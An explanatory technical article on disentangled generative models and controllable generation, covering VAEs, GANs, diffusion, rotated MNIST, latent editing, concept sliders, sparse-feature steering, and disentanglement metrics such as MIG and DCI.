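# Controllable generation with disentangled models, and the limits of known variation factors

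## What is a disentangled generative model?

A generative model is a program, now usually a neural network, that produces new data resembling the data it was trained on, such as faces, speech or handwritten digits. Many of these models start from a latent code, a list of numbers that a network turns into a piece of data. In an ordinary model, the individual numbers have no meaning of their own, and changing one may make a face older, turn it to the left and darken the background all at once. A generative model is disentangled when separate parts of its code correspond to separate properties of the data, so that a person can change one property without changing the others.

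Researchers call these properties factors of variation. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with Shape3D, a dataset of simple computer-drawn scenes. Six factors determine every picture: an object's size, shape and colour, the wall colour, the floor colour, and the viewing angle. In a disentangled code for Shape3D, the part that represents the object's shape changes when the shape changes and stays constant otherwise.

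Photographs and medical scans come without such a list, and a coarser division is often enough. It puts all factors into two groups. The semantic content *c* consists of the factors that fix what a task asks about, such as which digit an image shows. The variation *s* consists of the factors that change the image but not the answer, such as the thickness of the pen stroke. Together they produce the datum *x*:

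*x* = *g*(*c*, *s*)

Here *g* is the decoder, the network that maps a code to a datum. An encoder goes the other way, from a datum to its code. With both networks one can encode two images, exchange their variation codes and decode again, which should give the first digit in the second digit's handwriting. Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, did this with MNIST, the standard collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. They printed the results as a grid in which every column keeps one digit and every row keeps one style. (Their words for content and variation are "specified" and "unspecified" factors; other papers write "style" or "nuisance" for variation.)

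*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that *g* is smooth and invertible, so no two codes give the same picture, and a picture holds enough information to recover its code. The paper also lets content influence variation. For instance, a crossbar through the stem is a habit of handwriting that belongs mostly to sevens. Much of the earlier work assumes that the factors are statistically independent. Using separate symbols for content and variation doesn't guarantee that a network will keep their information separate. Mathieu and colleagues point out that a network trained only to reproduce its input could send everything through *s* and ignore *c*. Leakage takes two forms: the code for one factor contains information about another, or a person who means to change only one factor also changes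 another.

### Three ways to generate

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a decoder together. For each image the encoder returns a mean and a spread for every coordinate of the code. The program draws a code *z* at random from that range, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training maximises

E[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term is larger when the reconstruction is more faithful. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes *q*(*z* | *x*) is from a fixed reference distribution *p*(*z*), usually a set of independent standard normal variables. This penalty also pushes the coordinates of *z* towards independence, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be why VAEs can separate factors on simple data. Drawing *z* from *p*(*z*) and decoding it produces a new image. The β-VAE variant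 multiplies the penalty by a number β, and values above one tend to give more disentangled codes but worse reconstructions.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random codes into images, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates which images are real and which are generated. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. A plain GAN has no direct way to find the code of an existing photograph because it has no encoder, though an encoder can be added. Mathieu and colleagues added a discriminator to a VAE because, when two images exchange variation codes, there is no correct image to compare the result with. The discriminator instead checks whether the new image still passes for a member of its class.

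Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Training adds random noise to an image over many steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the noise at each step. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise it predicts. In the basic design, the starting noise has as many numbers as the image, and the model has no compact code with a place for each factor. Control usually comes from an additional input, such as a class label or a text description. Many image generators run the whole process on the compressed code of an autoencoder instead of on pixels.

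### One coordinate per factor, or two blocks

The word "disentangled" covers two aims that are easy to confuse. The more ambitious one is to give every factor its own latent variable, which responds to that factor and hardly at all to the others. This is the common textbook definition.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) notes that there is no agreed definition of disentanglement. Some definitions require that moving one coordinate changes only one factor, while others require that changing one factor moves only one coordinate. A model can easily meet one requirement without meeting the other. If two coordinates both control the angle of a digit and nothing else, moving either of them changes only the angle, but changing the angle moves both. If one coordinate controls both angle and stroke thickness, changing the angle moves only that coordinate, but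 moving it changes both properties.

A single number is sometimes not enough to represent a factor. Angles, for example, run in a circle, so 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours although the numbers are far apart. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) therefore distinguishes scalar-based codes from vector-based ones, which give each factor its own vector. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Higgins and colleagues also assign each factor a subspace, which a symmetry transformation such as rotation can change without affecting the others.

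The more modest aim is to separate content from variation in two blocks, without separating the factors within either block. von Kügelgen and colleagues use this division, and so does Disentanglement-constrained Domain Generalization (DDG), the method in *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The paper limits DDG to two blocks because known factors that precisely match real shifts are hard to supply.

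When a code is divided only into a content block and a variation block, a user may not be able to control each factor with a single number. Suppose the variation block for a digit holds two numbers. In one model they are the angle and the stroke thickness, and in another they are the sum and difference of the two. Both models keep the digit's identity out of the block, and both let a person transfer a complete style from one image to another. Only the first lets a person rotate the digit by changing one number without also changing the stroke thickness. However, a code with one coordinate per factor doesn't mark which coordinates are content, because that depends on the task.

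### The rotated digits

The running example comes from *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders* (2015), in which Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues took 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, and made five copies of the set, rotated counterclockwise by 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees respectively. Together with the original set, these form six domains. A domain is a setting with its own data distribution, and the distributions differ here because rotating the same digits changes which pixels the ink covers.

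Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) changed the procedure in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They divided all 70,000 MNIST digits evenly among the six angles because they considered using the same digits for training and testing a leak of test data. Each angle then has about 11,667 images, which *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) also lists.

A domain label identifies the domain an image came from, here "30 degrees" or "45 degrees". It only approximates the value of a factor. Ghifary and colleagues note that their unrotated set is not exactly at 0 degrees, since the original images vary in appearance. The label includes the rotation the researchers applied but not the slant already in the handwriting. The approximation is worse with real data. A label such as "hospital 3" identifies a place, but not whether the scanners, the patients or the staff's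 habits make that hospital's images different.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. To produce one on purpose, researchers train a classifier on five of the angles and test it on the sixth. One such split in *DIVA* (2019) trains on 0 to 60 degrees and tests on 75. The task is called domain generalization if the learner sees no data from the test domain, and domain adaptation if it may see unlabelled test images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that without any test data, one has to assume that something stays the same across all domains, seen and unseen, and nobody can check that assumption beforehand.

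The harm a shift does depends on where the missing angle lies. In the experiments of Ghifary and colleagues, a classifier working on raw pixels got 74.1% of the digits right when the unseen angle was 15 degrees, with training angles on both sides of it. Accuracy fell to 52.4% at 0 degrees and 55.4% at 75 degrees, the two ends of the range, although the classifier had seen the same handwritten digits at five other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report much higher accuracy for a modern network trained on the larger version: 99.0% at 15 degrees, 95.6% at 0 and 96.7% at 75. Rotated digits are now a mild test, though the ends of the range are still harder.

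In the rotated digits dataset built by Ghifary and colleagues, every digit is equally common at every angle, so the angle doesn't help predict the label. Suppose instead that nearly all the sevens in the training data leaned by 60 degrees and nearly all the ones stood upright. A classifier could then score well by measuring the tilt, but it would misclassify upright sevens. A link between variation and label that holds in the training data but may break elsewhere is called a spurious correlation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention the backgrounds of objects as a common real case.

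Colored MNIST, another variant of the digits, deliberately includes a spurious correlation between colour and label. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) describes its three domains, in which the images are red or green. The colour disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in the first domain, 20% in the second and 90% in the third, while the shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three. Colour is therefore a better guide than shape in the first two domains, but a classifier that relies on it will be wrong 90% of the time in the third. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines the two datasets, so that each domain has its own angle and its own link between colour and label.

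### What the data can settle, and what the task decides

Identifiability concerns whether a training procedure can find the true factors at all. Latent factors are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, apart from harmless relabelling, such as measuring an angle in radians instead of degrees or storing it in the fifth coordinate instead of the second. Mixing angle and thickness is a failure if the aim was one coordinate per factor, but it is harmless if both belong to the same variation block. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove identifiability for blocks rather than individual factors. Under their assumptions, the learned code matches the true content up to an invertible mapping, so it holds all of the content and none of the variation, although its coordinates are arbitrary. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*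 (2020) explains that no method can learn disentangled codes for arbitrary data without some assumption or supervision.

Rotation is an example of a factor that data cannot fully determine. Kwon, Choi and Ryu (2023), in *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations*, trained an encoder that splits an image into a semantic code, an angle and a shift in position. They assume that every orientation is equally likely, so an image and its rotated copy are equally good evidence about the underlying object, and no amount of data can show which orientation is the true one. The encoder can recover the angle between two copies of the same image, but the zero angle is a convention, which Kwon and colleagues set with a rule about the image's centre of mass.

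The same work shows that whether a factor counts as content or variation depends on the task. Kwon and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by random angles from 0 to 360 degrees and trained the semantic code to be the same for an image and all its rotated copies. They then sorted the codes into ten clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the true digits for 90.4% of the images, and many of the errors were between 6 and 9, because a code that ignores rotation loses much of the information that separates those two digits. When they removed the nines, the figure rose to 98%. Plankton under a microscope lie in random orientations, so ignoring rotation loses no useful information about them.

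Rotation can confuse other characters besides 6 and 9, the best-known case. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) adds the pair 2 and 5, and *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) notes that a 1 on its side is the Chinese character for one. However, rotation apparently does not erase every difference between a handwritten 6 and a 9. In *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021), a network's consistency on sixes and nines dropped by only 2–3% when the researchers turned the images upside down. They suspect that the network uses features that people find hard to see.

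A 6 rotated by 0 to 75 degrees is still far from the half turn that would make it a 9, so the angle can reasonably count as variation. If the rotation can cover the full circle, the angle is partly content, at least for some digits. For a program that straightens scanned pages, the angle is the only content and the digit's identity is variation. The formal definitions still leave this choice to the researcher. Von Kügelgen and colleagues define content as whatever stays fixed under a chosen set of transformations, so a researcher who includes half turns in that set has already decided that the difference between 6 and 9 matters little. Mathieu and colleagues conclude that factors that are useless for one task may be important for a closely related one, so it is better to store them separately than to discard them. A generator needs these factors in any case, because it has to draw each digit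 at some angle.

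## Why does separating factors make a generator controllable?

A generator is controllable if a person can ask for a property and get it. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Data Generation by Deep Learning*, define the task as producing a datum whose properties match target values set by the user. An ordinary generator is hard to control because nobody knows which code produces a particular image, such as the same seven leaning further. The user could draw codes at random until a suitable image turned up, but suitable images become rarer with every property the user fixes. With a disentangled code, the user can reach the target faster by taking an image that is nearly right and changing one part of its code.

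### Three ways to edit a code

The simplest edit moves one coordinate. Let *z* be the code and *e*ᵢ a list of zeros with a single one in place *i*. The edited image is

*x*′ = *g*(*z* + δ*e*ᵢ)

where δ is the size of the step. Researchers call a row of images with growing δ a traversal, and they use it to see what a coordinate does.

A swap replaces a whole block. To draw the digit from image A in the handwriting of image B, the decoder receives A's content and B's variation:

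*x*′ = *g*(*c*_A, *s*_B)

The grid of digits by Mathieu and colleagues consists of such swaps. The user can specify a handwriting style by giving an example of it, without having to express it as a number.

Interpolation moves a block part of the way from one example to another:

*x*′ = *g*(*c*_A, (1 − τ)*s*_A + τ*s*_B), with τ between 0 and 1

Interpolating between two images' codes gives in-between styles that neither image has, provided the codes along the straight line between them are sensible. If a coordinate stores an angle in degrees, the midpoint between 359 and 1 is 180, so the digit turns upside down on the way between two nearly identical positions. Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), in *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models*, show a milder failure. When they interpolated between the text codes for a dog in a hat and a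 monkey in a hat, the images from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion switched animals abruptly between τ = 0.5 and 0.6. The images changed more gradually with a diffusion model that takes an image's representation as input instead of text.

*Controlla* (Murthy, Karimi Monsefi and Ramnath, 2026) applies a block edit to faces. Its generator has the form *g*(*z*_attr, *z*_id), where *z*_attr encodes the emotion and *z*_id encodes the person's identity, taken from a reference photograph. The user moves *z*_attr along a path through related emotions and leaves *z*_id unchanged. Like all of these edits, this works only if *z*_attr encodes nothing the user wants to keep.

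### What happens when a code mixes the factors

Let *f* be the list of true factors, and suppose the learned code is an invertible linear mixture of them. Then some matrix *L* turns the code back into the factors:

*f* = *Lz*

If a person adds δ to coordinate *j*, the factors become

*L*(*z* + δ*e*ⱼ) = *f* + δ · (column *j* of *L*)

Factor *i* therefore changes by δ*L*ᵢⱼ. Every factor with a nonzero entry in column *j* changes, including any the user wanted to keep fixed. A coordinate controls a single factor exactly when its column has one nonzero entry.

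Take a digit with two factors: its angle *a*, in units of ten degrees, and its stroke thickness *b*, in pixels. Suppose the model has learned their sum and difference, *z*₁ = *a* + *b* and *z*₂ = *a* − *b*. Solving for the factors gives *a* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/2 and *b* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/2, so every entry of *L* is ½ or −½ and no column has a zero. A user wants to turn a digit from 30 to 50 degrees:

| | *z*₁ | *z*₂ | Angle | Thickness |
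|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original digit | 5 | 1 | 30° | 2 pixels |
| Raise *z*₁ by 4 | 9 | 1 | 50° | 4 pixels |
| Raise both by 2 | 7 | 3 | 50° | 2 pixels |

Raising *z*₁ alone gives the right angle but doubles the thickness. The edit in the last row gives exactly the image the user wanted, so the mixed code has lost no information. But to find that edit the user has to know *L*, and estimating *L* requires images with known angle and thickness. In a neural network the mixture is usually also nonlinear. *L* then becomes a table of local slopes that differs from image to image, so a correction that works for one digit may fail for another.

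Swapping one block of a two-block code causes unwanted changes when entries of *L* link that block to the other block's factors. If the variation code also affects content, changing the handwriting can turn a seven into a one. Swapping a content code that also affects variation gives the correct digit but changes its style.

Uncorrelated coordinates can still mix factors. The covariance of *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* is the variance of *a* minus the variance of *b*, which is zero when the two factors are independent and vary equally. The coordinates of the code in the table would then be uncorrelated, but changing one of them would still change both factors. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, raise this objection to earlier diffusion methods, which mostly encouraged statistical independence.

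Some links between factors come from the world rather than from the latent code. Wang, Du and colleagues give two examples: night scenes are usually dark, and larger alkane molecules dissolve less well in water. A generator could in principle produce a bright night scene, even if its training data contained few of them. But no code can separate size from solubility in alkanes, because the two are chemically linked.

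### Building controls in during training

The best-known early method is the β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues (2017) presented in *Beta-VAE*. It multiplies the Kullback–Leibler penalty in the VAE's objective by β, which controls how strongly the objective penalizes information in the code. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) explain the effect in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* by treating each coordinate as a noisy channel. A coordinate adds no penalty if the encoder returns mean 0 and spread 1 for every image, but then it carries no information. To make it carry information, the encoder has to move the means apart or shrink the spreads, and both raise the penalty. With a large β, encoding a factor improves the objective only if it greatly improves the reconstruction.

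They tested the idea on images of small white shapes against a black background, with a limit on total information that rose during training from 0.5 to 25 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 5 nats the model encoded only position, because drawing a shape even a few pixels off makes the reconstruction very poor. It added size at around 6 nats, then the type of shape, and at 23.8 nats it also reproduced rotation. The model received the true factors as input, so the result shows how much each factor helps reconstruction, not that a network can discover the factors.

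Burgess and colleagues propose that this unequal worth aligns coordinates with factors, because different factors need different precision and the encoder can set precision only for individual coordinates. This is plausible, but horizontal and vertical position are worth the same, so it doesn't explain why each should get its own coordinate. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that the value of the objective never rises as β grows, and gives this as the reason for the method's worse reconstructions.

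Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, built controls into a GAN. InfoGAN splits the generator's random input into noise ε and a short code *u*, and adds a third network *Q*, which looks at a generated image and estimates the *u* that produced it. Training solves

min over *G*, *Q*; max over *D*: *V*(*D*, *G*) − λ*L*_I(*G*, *Q*)

*V* is the usual contest between generator *G* and discriminator *D*. The new term is

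*L*_I = E[log *Q*(*u* | *x*)] + *H*(*u*)

Its first part is larger when *Q* estimates the code well. The second, the entropy of *u*, is constant once the designer fixes how to draw the code. Together they give a lower bound on the mutual information between code and image, or how much the image reveals about the code. The weight λ sets how much this bound counts, and the generator now incurs a penalty if it ignores *u*.

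For MNIST, the researchers supplied one code with ten categories and two continuous codes between −1 and 1. The model was trained without labels, but the ten categories came to match the ten digits closely enough to classify them with 5% error. One continuous code controlled the digit's lean and the other its width. As the digit leaned, the generator also adjusted details such as stroke thickness to keep the image natural. The researchers regard this as a strength, though by a strict standard it is leakage, because the code for lean should change only the lean.

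The objective explains why the codes have visible effects, but not why each code has only one. If the generator used *u*₂ + *u*₃ for the lean and *u*₂ − *u*₃ for the width, *Q* could still recover both codes from the image, and the mutual information would be just as high. The clean separation on MNIST must therefore depend partly on the choice of codes, the networks and the data.

More recent methods build on diffusion and on flow matching, a related technique in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to data. Chi and colleagues first compress an image to a code *z*₁ with an existing encoder. They draw noise *z*₀, choose a random time *t* between 0 and 1, and form the mixture *z*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*z*₀ + *tz*₁. The straight path from noise to image has velocity *z*₁ − *z*₀, and the network *v* learns to predict it:

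*L*_FM = E‖*v*(*z*ₜ, *S*, *t*) − (*z*₁ − *z*₀)‖²

*S* is a set of factor tokens, usually 20 short vectors that a second encoder extracts from the image. Because this loss checks only the total velocity, several tokens could do the same work. The model therefore divides the velocity among the tokens, giving each a share at every position in the image, and adds a penalty:

*L* = *L*_FM + λ*L*_orth

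*L*_orth is the average squared cosine between the shares of two tokens, so it is small when different tokens account for different parts of the velocity.

To test control, the researchers replaced one token of a source image with the same token from a target image. On computer-drawn scenes, this transferred the wall colour or the object's shape without changing the other visible properties. They also scored how specific each part of the code is to one factor, on a scale from 0 to 1. On MPI3D-toy, a dataset of images with seven annotated factors, the full method scored 0.710, and removing the penalty lowered the score to 0.637. The full method feeds tokens into the network through cross-attention, which lets each position in the image draw on individual tokens. Feeding them in by a simpler route lowered the score to 0.440. Cross-attention mattered more than the penalty here, which makes sense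 because the penalty discourages tokens from sharing positions, and an object's shape and colour occupy the same positions.

Adding tokens doesn't always make editing easier. On MPI3D-toy, going from 10 to 30 tokens raised the score for how specific each token is from 0.649 to 0.757, but the score for how concentrated each factor is in one token fell from 0.609 to 0.573. Information about a factor was spread over more tokens, so a user may have to swap several to change one property completely.

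### Finding controls in a finished model

Large generators are expensive to train, so many researchers look for controls in models that already exist. The earliest successes were directions in the latent space of GANs. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, generated faces, scored them for attributes such as age and eyeglasses, and trained a linear classifier on the latent codes for each attribute. The classifier's boundary has a perpendicular direction *n*, of length one, and the edit is

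*z*′ = *z* + α*n*

The classifiers for five attributes were over 95% accurate on faces with clear scores and between 75% and 90% accurate on all 480,000 faces, so a straight boundary is a good approximation but not exact.

Factors can still mix if their directions are not orthogonal. If *n*₁ stands for age and *n*₂ for eyeglasses, a step α along *n*₁ also moves the code by α(*n*₁ᵀ*n*₂) along *n*₂. Shen and colleagues remove this effect by editing along *n*₁ − (*n*₁ᵀ*n*₂)*n*₂ instead. If *n*₁ᵀ*n*₂ = 0.6, the plain edit moves the eyeglasses score by 0.6 for every unit of age (with both scores on the same scale), but the corrected edit leaves it unchanged. The corrected edit also moves age by only 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 per unit of α, so the user has to move the code further for the same change in age. That distance is limited, because faces stopped resembling the same person when the code moved too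 far from the boundary.

This correction needs a classifier for every attribute the user wants to protect. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) needs no labels. It samples many codes and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. A user then moves codes along these directions with sliders and names the useful ones. A single direction can change several properties at once. For example, one of the first components for faces changed both head rotation and gender. Applying it only to the first three layers of the generator isolated the rotation better. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found these directions highly entangled. They got less entangled ones with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.

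Some of the entanglement comes from the training photographs. When Härkönen and colleagues made a car sportier, the background turned into an open road, probably because advertisements show sports cars that way. A control for wrinkles made adults look older but had almost no effect on children. The same problem occurs in newer models. To make a face bald, Karthikeyan and colleagues averaged the representations of all bald faces and added the average to that face's representation. The edit could also make the person look male, since most bald people in the data are men.

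### Concept sliders

Diffusion models lack the compact latent code of a GAN, so Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, looked for directions in the network's weights. For each chosen layer with weight matrix *W*₀, a slider adds a change Δ*W*, scaled by a number α:

*W* = *W*₀ + αΔ*W*, with Δ*W* = *BA*

The change is called "low-rank" because *B* and *A* are narrow matrices. A full change to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million numbers, but at rank 4, *B* and *A* have 8,000 in total. Setting α to 0 gives the original model. A larger α strengthens the edit, and a negative α reverses it.

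An age slider learns from the original model's own noise predictions, written *n̂* here. The model with the slider has to predict

*n̂*(person) + η Σₚ [*n̂*(old person, *p*) − *n̂*(young person, *p*)]

where η sets the strength of the training signal and *p* runs over attributes to preserve, such as the names of races. Each *p* appears on both sides of a difference, so its own contribution largely cancels and mainly the effect of age remains. On 2,500 images the share whose apparent race or gender changed along with age was 0.10. It was 0.36 without the preserved attributes and 0.19 without the low-rank restriction.

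The cancellation protects only the properties someone thought to list. Gandikota and colleagues call this a limitation and would prefer to choose the properties automatically. For properties that are hard to describe, such as the shape of an eyebrow, they instead trained sliders on pairs of before-and-after images, applying the weight change negatively to one image and positively to the other.

Later sliders require less training or none at all. *FreeSliders* (2025) needs none and also works on audio and video. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) moves along a direction in the text encoder's output, and *FlowSlider* (2026) derives its control from the dynamics of an existing image editor. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains one small weight change that turns the lights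 in a scene on or off, depending on its sign. *SliderEdit++* (2026) belongs to a line of work that applies sliders to written editing instructions, so a user can set how strongly the model follows each one.

*Measured Sliders* (Chen, Wei and Yin, 2026) defines each control by a formula on the pixels. Lighting direction, for example, is the average brightness of the right half of the image minus that of the left. Slider *k* is trained to change measurement *k* by a requested amount and leave every other measurement unchanged, which corresponds to a mixing matrix with one nonzero entry per column. Penalizing changes in the other measurements cut the largest side effect by 53% on one image model and 59% on another, at a similar edit strength.

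This works only for factors that a formula can measure and that are still visible in the small, rough preview of the image that the method checks during training. Sharpness is barely visible in that preview. A test before training predicted that a sharpness slider would fail, and the finished slider ordered images in reverse.

### Sparse features and causal minimality

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses causal minimality to explain when this hope is justified. Causal minimality is the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. In the paper's setting, "simplest" means few connections between concepts.

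One model arranges concepts in levels, with a whole face above and an eye below. Under certain assumptions, the learned concepts provably match the true ones one to one, apart from their order and the scale on which the model measures them. These assumptions include that every concept has a distinctive pattern of connections and that the concepts vary enough to be distinguishable in the data. If knights and horses always appear together, for example, the model learns them as a single concept.

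To apply the theory to Stable Diffusion, they trained sparse autoencoders at three stages of noise removal. The noisiest stage, step 899, should hold broad concepts, step 500 intermediate ones and step 100 details. They steer the image by adding a multiple of a feature's decoded direction to the activity *h* at the stage where they found it:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*D*(*v*)

Here *D* is the autoencoder's decoder and *v* selects the feature. In a picture of a cat, changing a high-level "full face" feature altered the entire face, including the fur pattern, while changing a lower-level "eye" feature altered only the shape and colour of the eyes.

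The cat is one chosen example, but a larger test also supports the difference between levels. The researchers generated images from 10,000 captions and switched off the most active feature at each stage. On a measure of visible difference, the images changed by 0.220 at step 899, 0.020 at step 500 and 0.002 at step 100. The levels also helped with editing. When adding mountains to a landscape, similarity to the original image was 0.91, against 0.83 for sparse features without levels, and the match with the requested text was about the same. For replacing a rock with a tree stump, the gain in similarity was only 0.01. These tests show that early features have wide effects and late ones narrow effects, but not that each feature is a true concept. That depends on assumptions that nobody can check directly in Stable Diffusion.

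### Controls that people can name and predict

A control is effective if moving it changes the intended property, and interpretable if a person can name it and predict what it will do to an image they haven't tried it on. A control can have either quality without the other.

Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, compare two devices that they attach to finished generators. The first converts the generator's internal code into a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling", plus a block for everything the names leave out, and then rebuilds the code from them. A user edits the image by changing the value of a concept. The second device only predicts concepts from the internal code. To make a face smile, an optimiser searches for a small change to the code that makes the device predict "smiling". The second device succeeded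 in 51.1% of edits and the first in 47.3%. But Kulkarni and colleagues don't count the second as an inherently interpretable model, because the image no longer passes through the named concepts. The user can't tell what the optimiser changed to produce the edit they asked for.

A control can also fail to do what its name says. Chen, Wei and Yin tried text-based concept sliders for lighting direction on 553 prompts. The light shifted in the right order across the slider's settings for only 33.5% of them, compared with 98.9% for their own slider. A name that fits one kind of image may not fit another. Härkönen and colleagues describe a direction that makes images bluer, which could mean winter for some kinds of object and night for others.

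The result is harder to predict when a person moves several sliders at once. With two of the measured sliders active, both properties changed in the requested direction in 96.7% of images, and with three, all did in 86.1%. The researchers also applied a stricter test, which required changes that were large enough and close to the requested size, limited side effects, and a recognisably similar image. Under this test, 45.2% of the pairs and 15.1% of the triples passed.

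## How is control measured, and how much is there?

Researchers measure control either by comparing the coordinates of the latent code with the true factors, or by making an edit and checking what changed in the output. Scores based on the latent code came first. They require a dataset with known values for every factor in every image, so most of these scores come from computer-drawn scenes.

### Scoring the code

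Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor *f*ₖ, one finds the coordinate that reveals the most about it and subtracts what the second-best coordinate reveals:

MIG = average over *k* of [*I*(*z*_best; *f*ₖ) − *I*(*z*_second; *f*ₖ)] / *H*(*f*ₖ)

*I* is mutual information, and the entropy *H*(*f*ₖ) is the total uncertainty about the factor, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Without the subtraction, a code that mixed two factors could still score well, because each coordinate would carry a fair amount of information about both.

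Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, extend three older scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). One trains a probe, a predictor that estimates each factor from the code, and records the share *R*ᵢⱼ that coordinate *i* contributes to predicting factor *j*. Informativeness is the accuracy of the probe. The disentanglement of coordinate *i* is

*D*ᵢ = 1 − *H*_K(*P*ᵢ)

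*P*ᵢ is row *i* of the table *R*, rescaled to add up to one, and *H*_K is its entropy with logarithms to base *K*, the number of factors. *D*ᵢ is 1 if coordinate *i* helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score *D* is the average of the *D*ᵢ, with more weight on coordinates the probe uses more. Completeness, *C*, is computed with the same formula from the columns of *R*, and is 1 if each factor needs only one coordinate.

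Suppose a digit's angle *a* and thickness *b* are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table shows scores for four codes, assuming that the probe divides credit evenly between equally useful coordinates. All four have perfect informativeness because a flexible probe can recover both factors from any of them.

| Code | MIG | *D* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ = *a*, *z*₂ = *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
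| *z*₁ = *a* + *b*, *z*₂ = *a* − *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *z*₁ = *a*, *z*₂ = *a*, *z*₃ = *b* | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| *z*₁ = 2*a* + *b*, *z*₂ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second code, *z*₁ can be 0, 1 or 2. The values 0 and 2 determine the angle, but 1, which occurs half the time, gives no information about it. So *z*₁ carries half a bit about the angle, out of a possible one. *z*₂ also carries half a bit, so the gap is zero. The third code stores the angle twice, which lowers completeness but not disentanglement.

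The last code combines both factors into one number from 0 to 3. Its MIG is perfect, but it would make a poor slider because moving from 1 to 2 changes both the angle and the thickness. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that, in practice too, a large β can gather all the factors into a single variable and raise the MIG, so it excluded such cases from its experiments.

A low score is also ambiguous. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows, for a simplified linear model, that MIG and two similar scores lose their meaning as the code loses information. A MIG near zero can therefore come from a code that thoroughly mixes the factors or from one that holds almost no information about them. Measuring informativeness helps to tell the two apart.

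MIG values from different papers are not always comparable, because papers can compute the metric differently. Chen and colleagues sampled codes from the encoder's distribution, while *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses the encoder's mean, with 10,000 images and 20 bins per coordinate.

Eastwood and colleagues connect their scores to identifiability. If *D*, *C* and informativeness are all 1, and the code has exactly as many coordinates as there are factors, then each coordinate matches one factor, up to order and relabelling. This result also requires a suitable measure of how much the probe relies on each coordinate. They add a score for explicitness, which is high when even a simple probe can recover the factors. On a dataset with seven factors, an autoencoder with 7 coordinates scored 0.92 for informativeness and 0.71 for explicitness,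 while one with 100 coordinates scored 1.0 and 0.90. A probe can recover the factors more easily from the larger code, but a person using that code to control generation would have 100 sliders to adjust.

### Testing the edited image

None of these scores is computed from edited images. The decoder could ignore a coordinate, or blur the image whenever that coordinate changes, without affecting the score. The scores also cover only the listed factors. When Chen and colleagues scored models on dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, they counted size, rotation and position as factors and treated the type of shape as noise. A model could then get a perfect MIG even if changing its position coordinate also turned squares into hearts. An edit may also require a combination of factors that was absent from the training data.

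Tests of the output usually work with counterfactual images, which show how a given picture would have looked if one factor had been different. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) writes the procedure as

*x*′ = *F*(*F*⁻¹(*x*, *v*), *v*′)

Here *v* is the list of known factor values and *v*′ the list after the edit. *F*⁻¹ extracts everything about the image that *v* doesn't determine, such as the particular handwriting, and *F* rebuilds the image with the new values. A causal graph specifies which factors affect which others. If thicker strokes also make the ink brighter, *v*′ must contain a new brightness as well as a new thickness.

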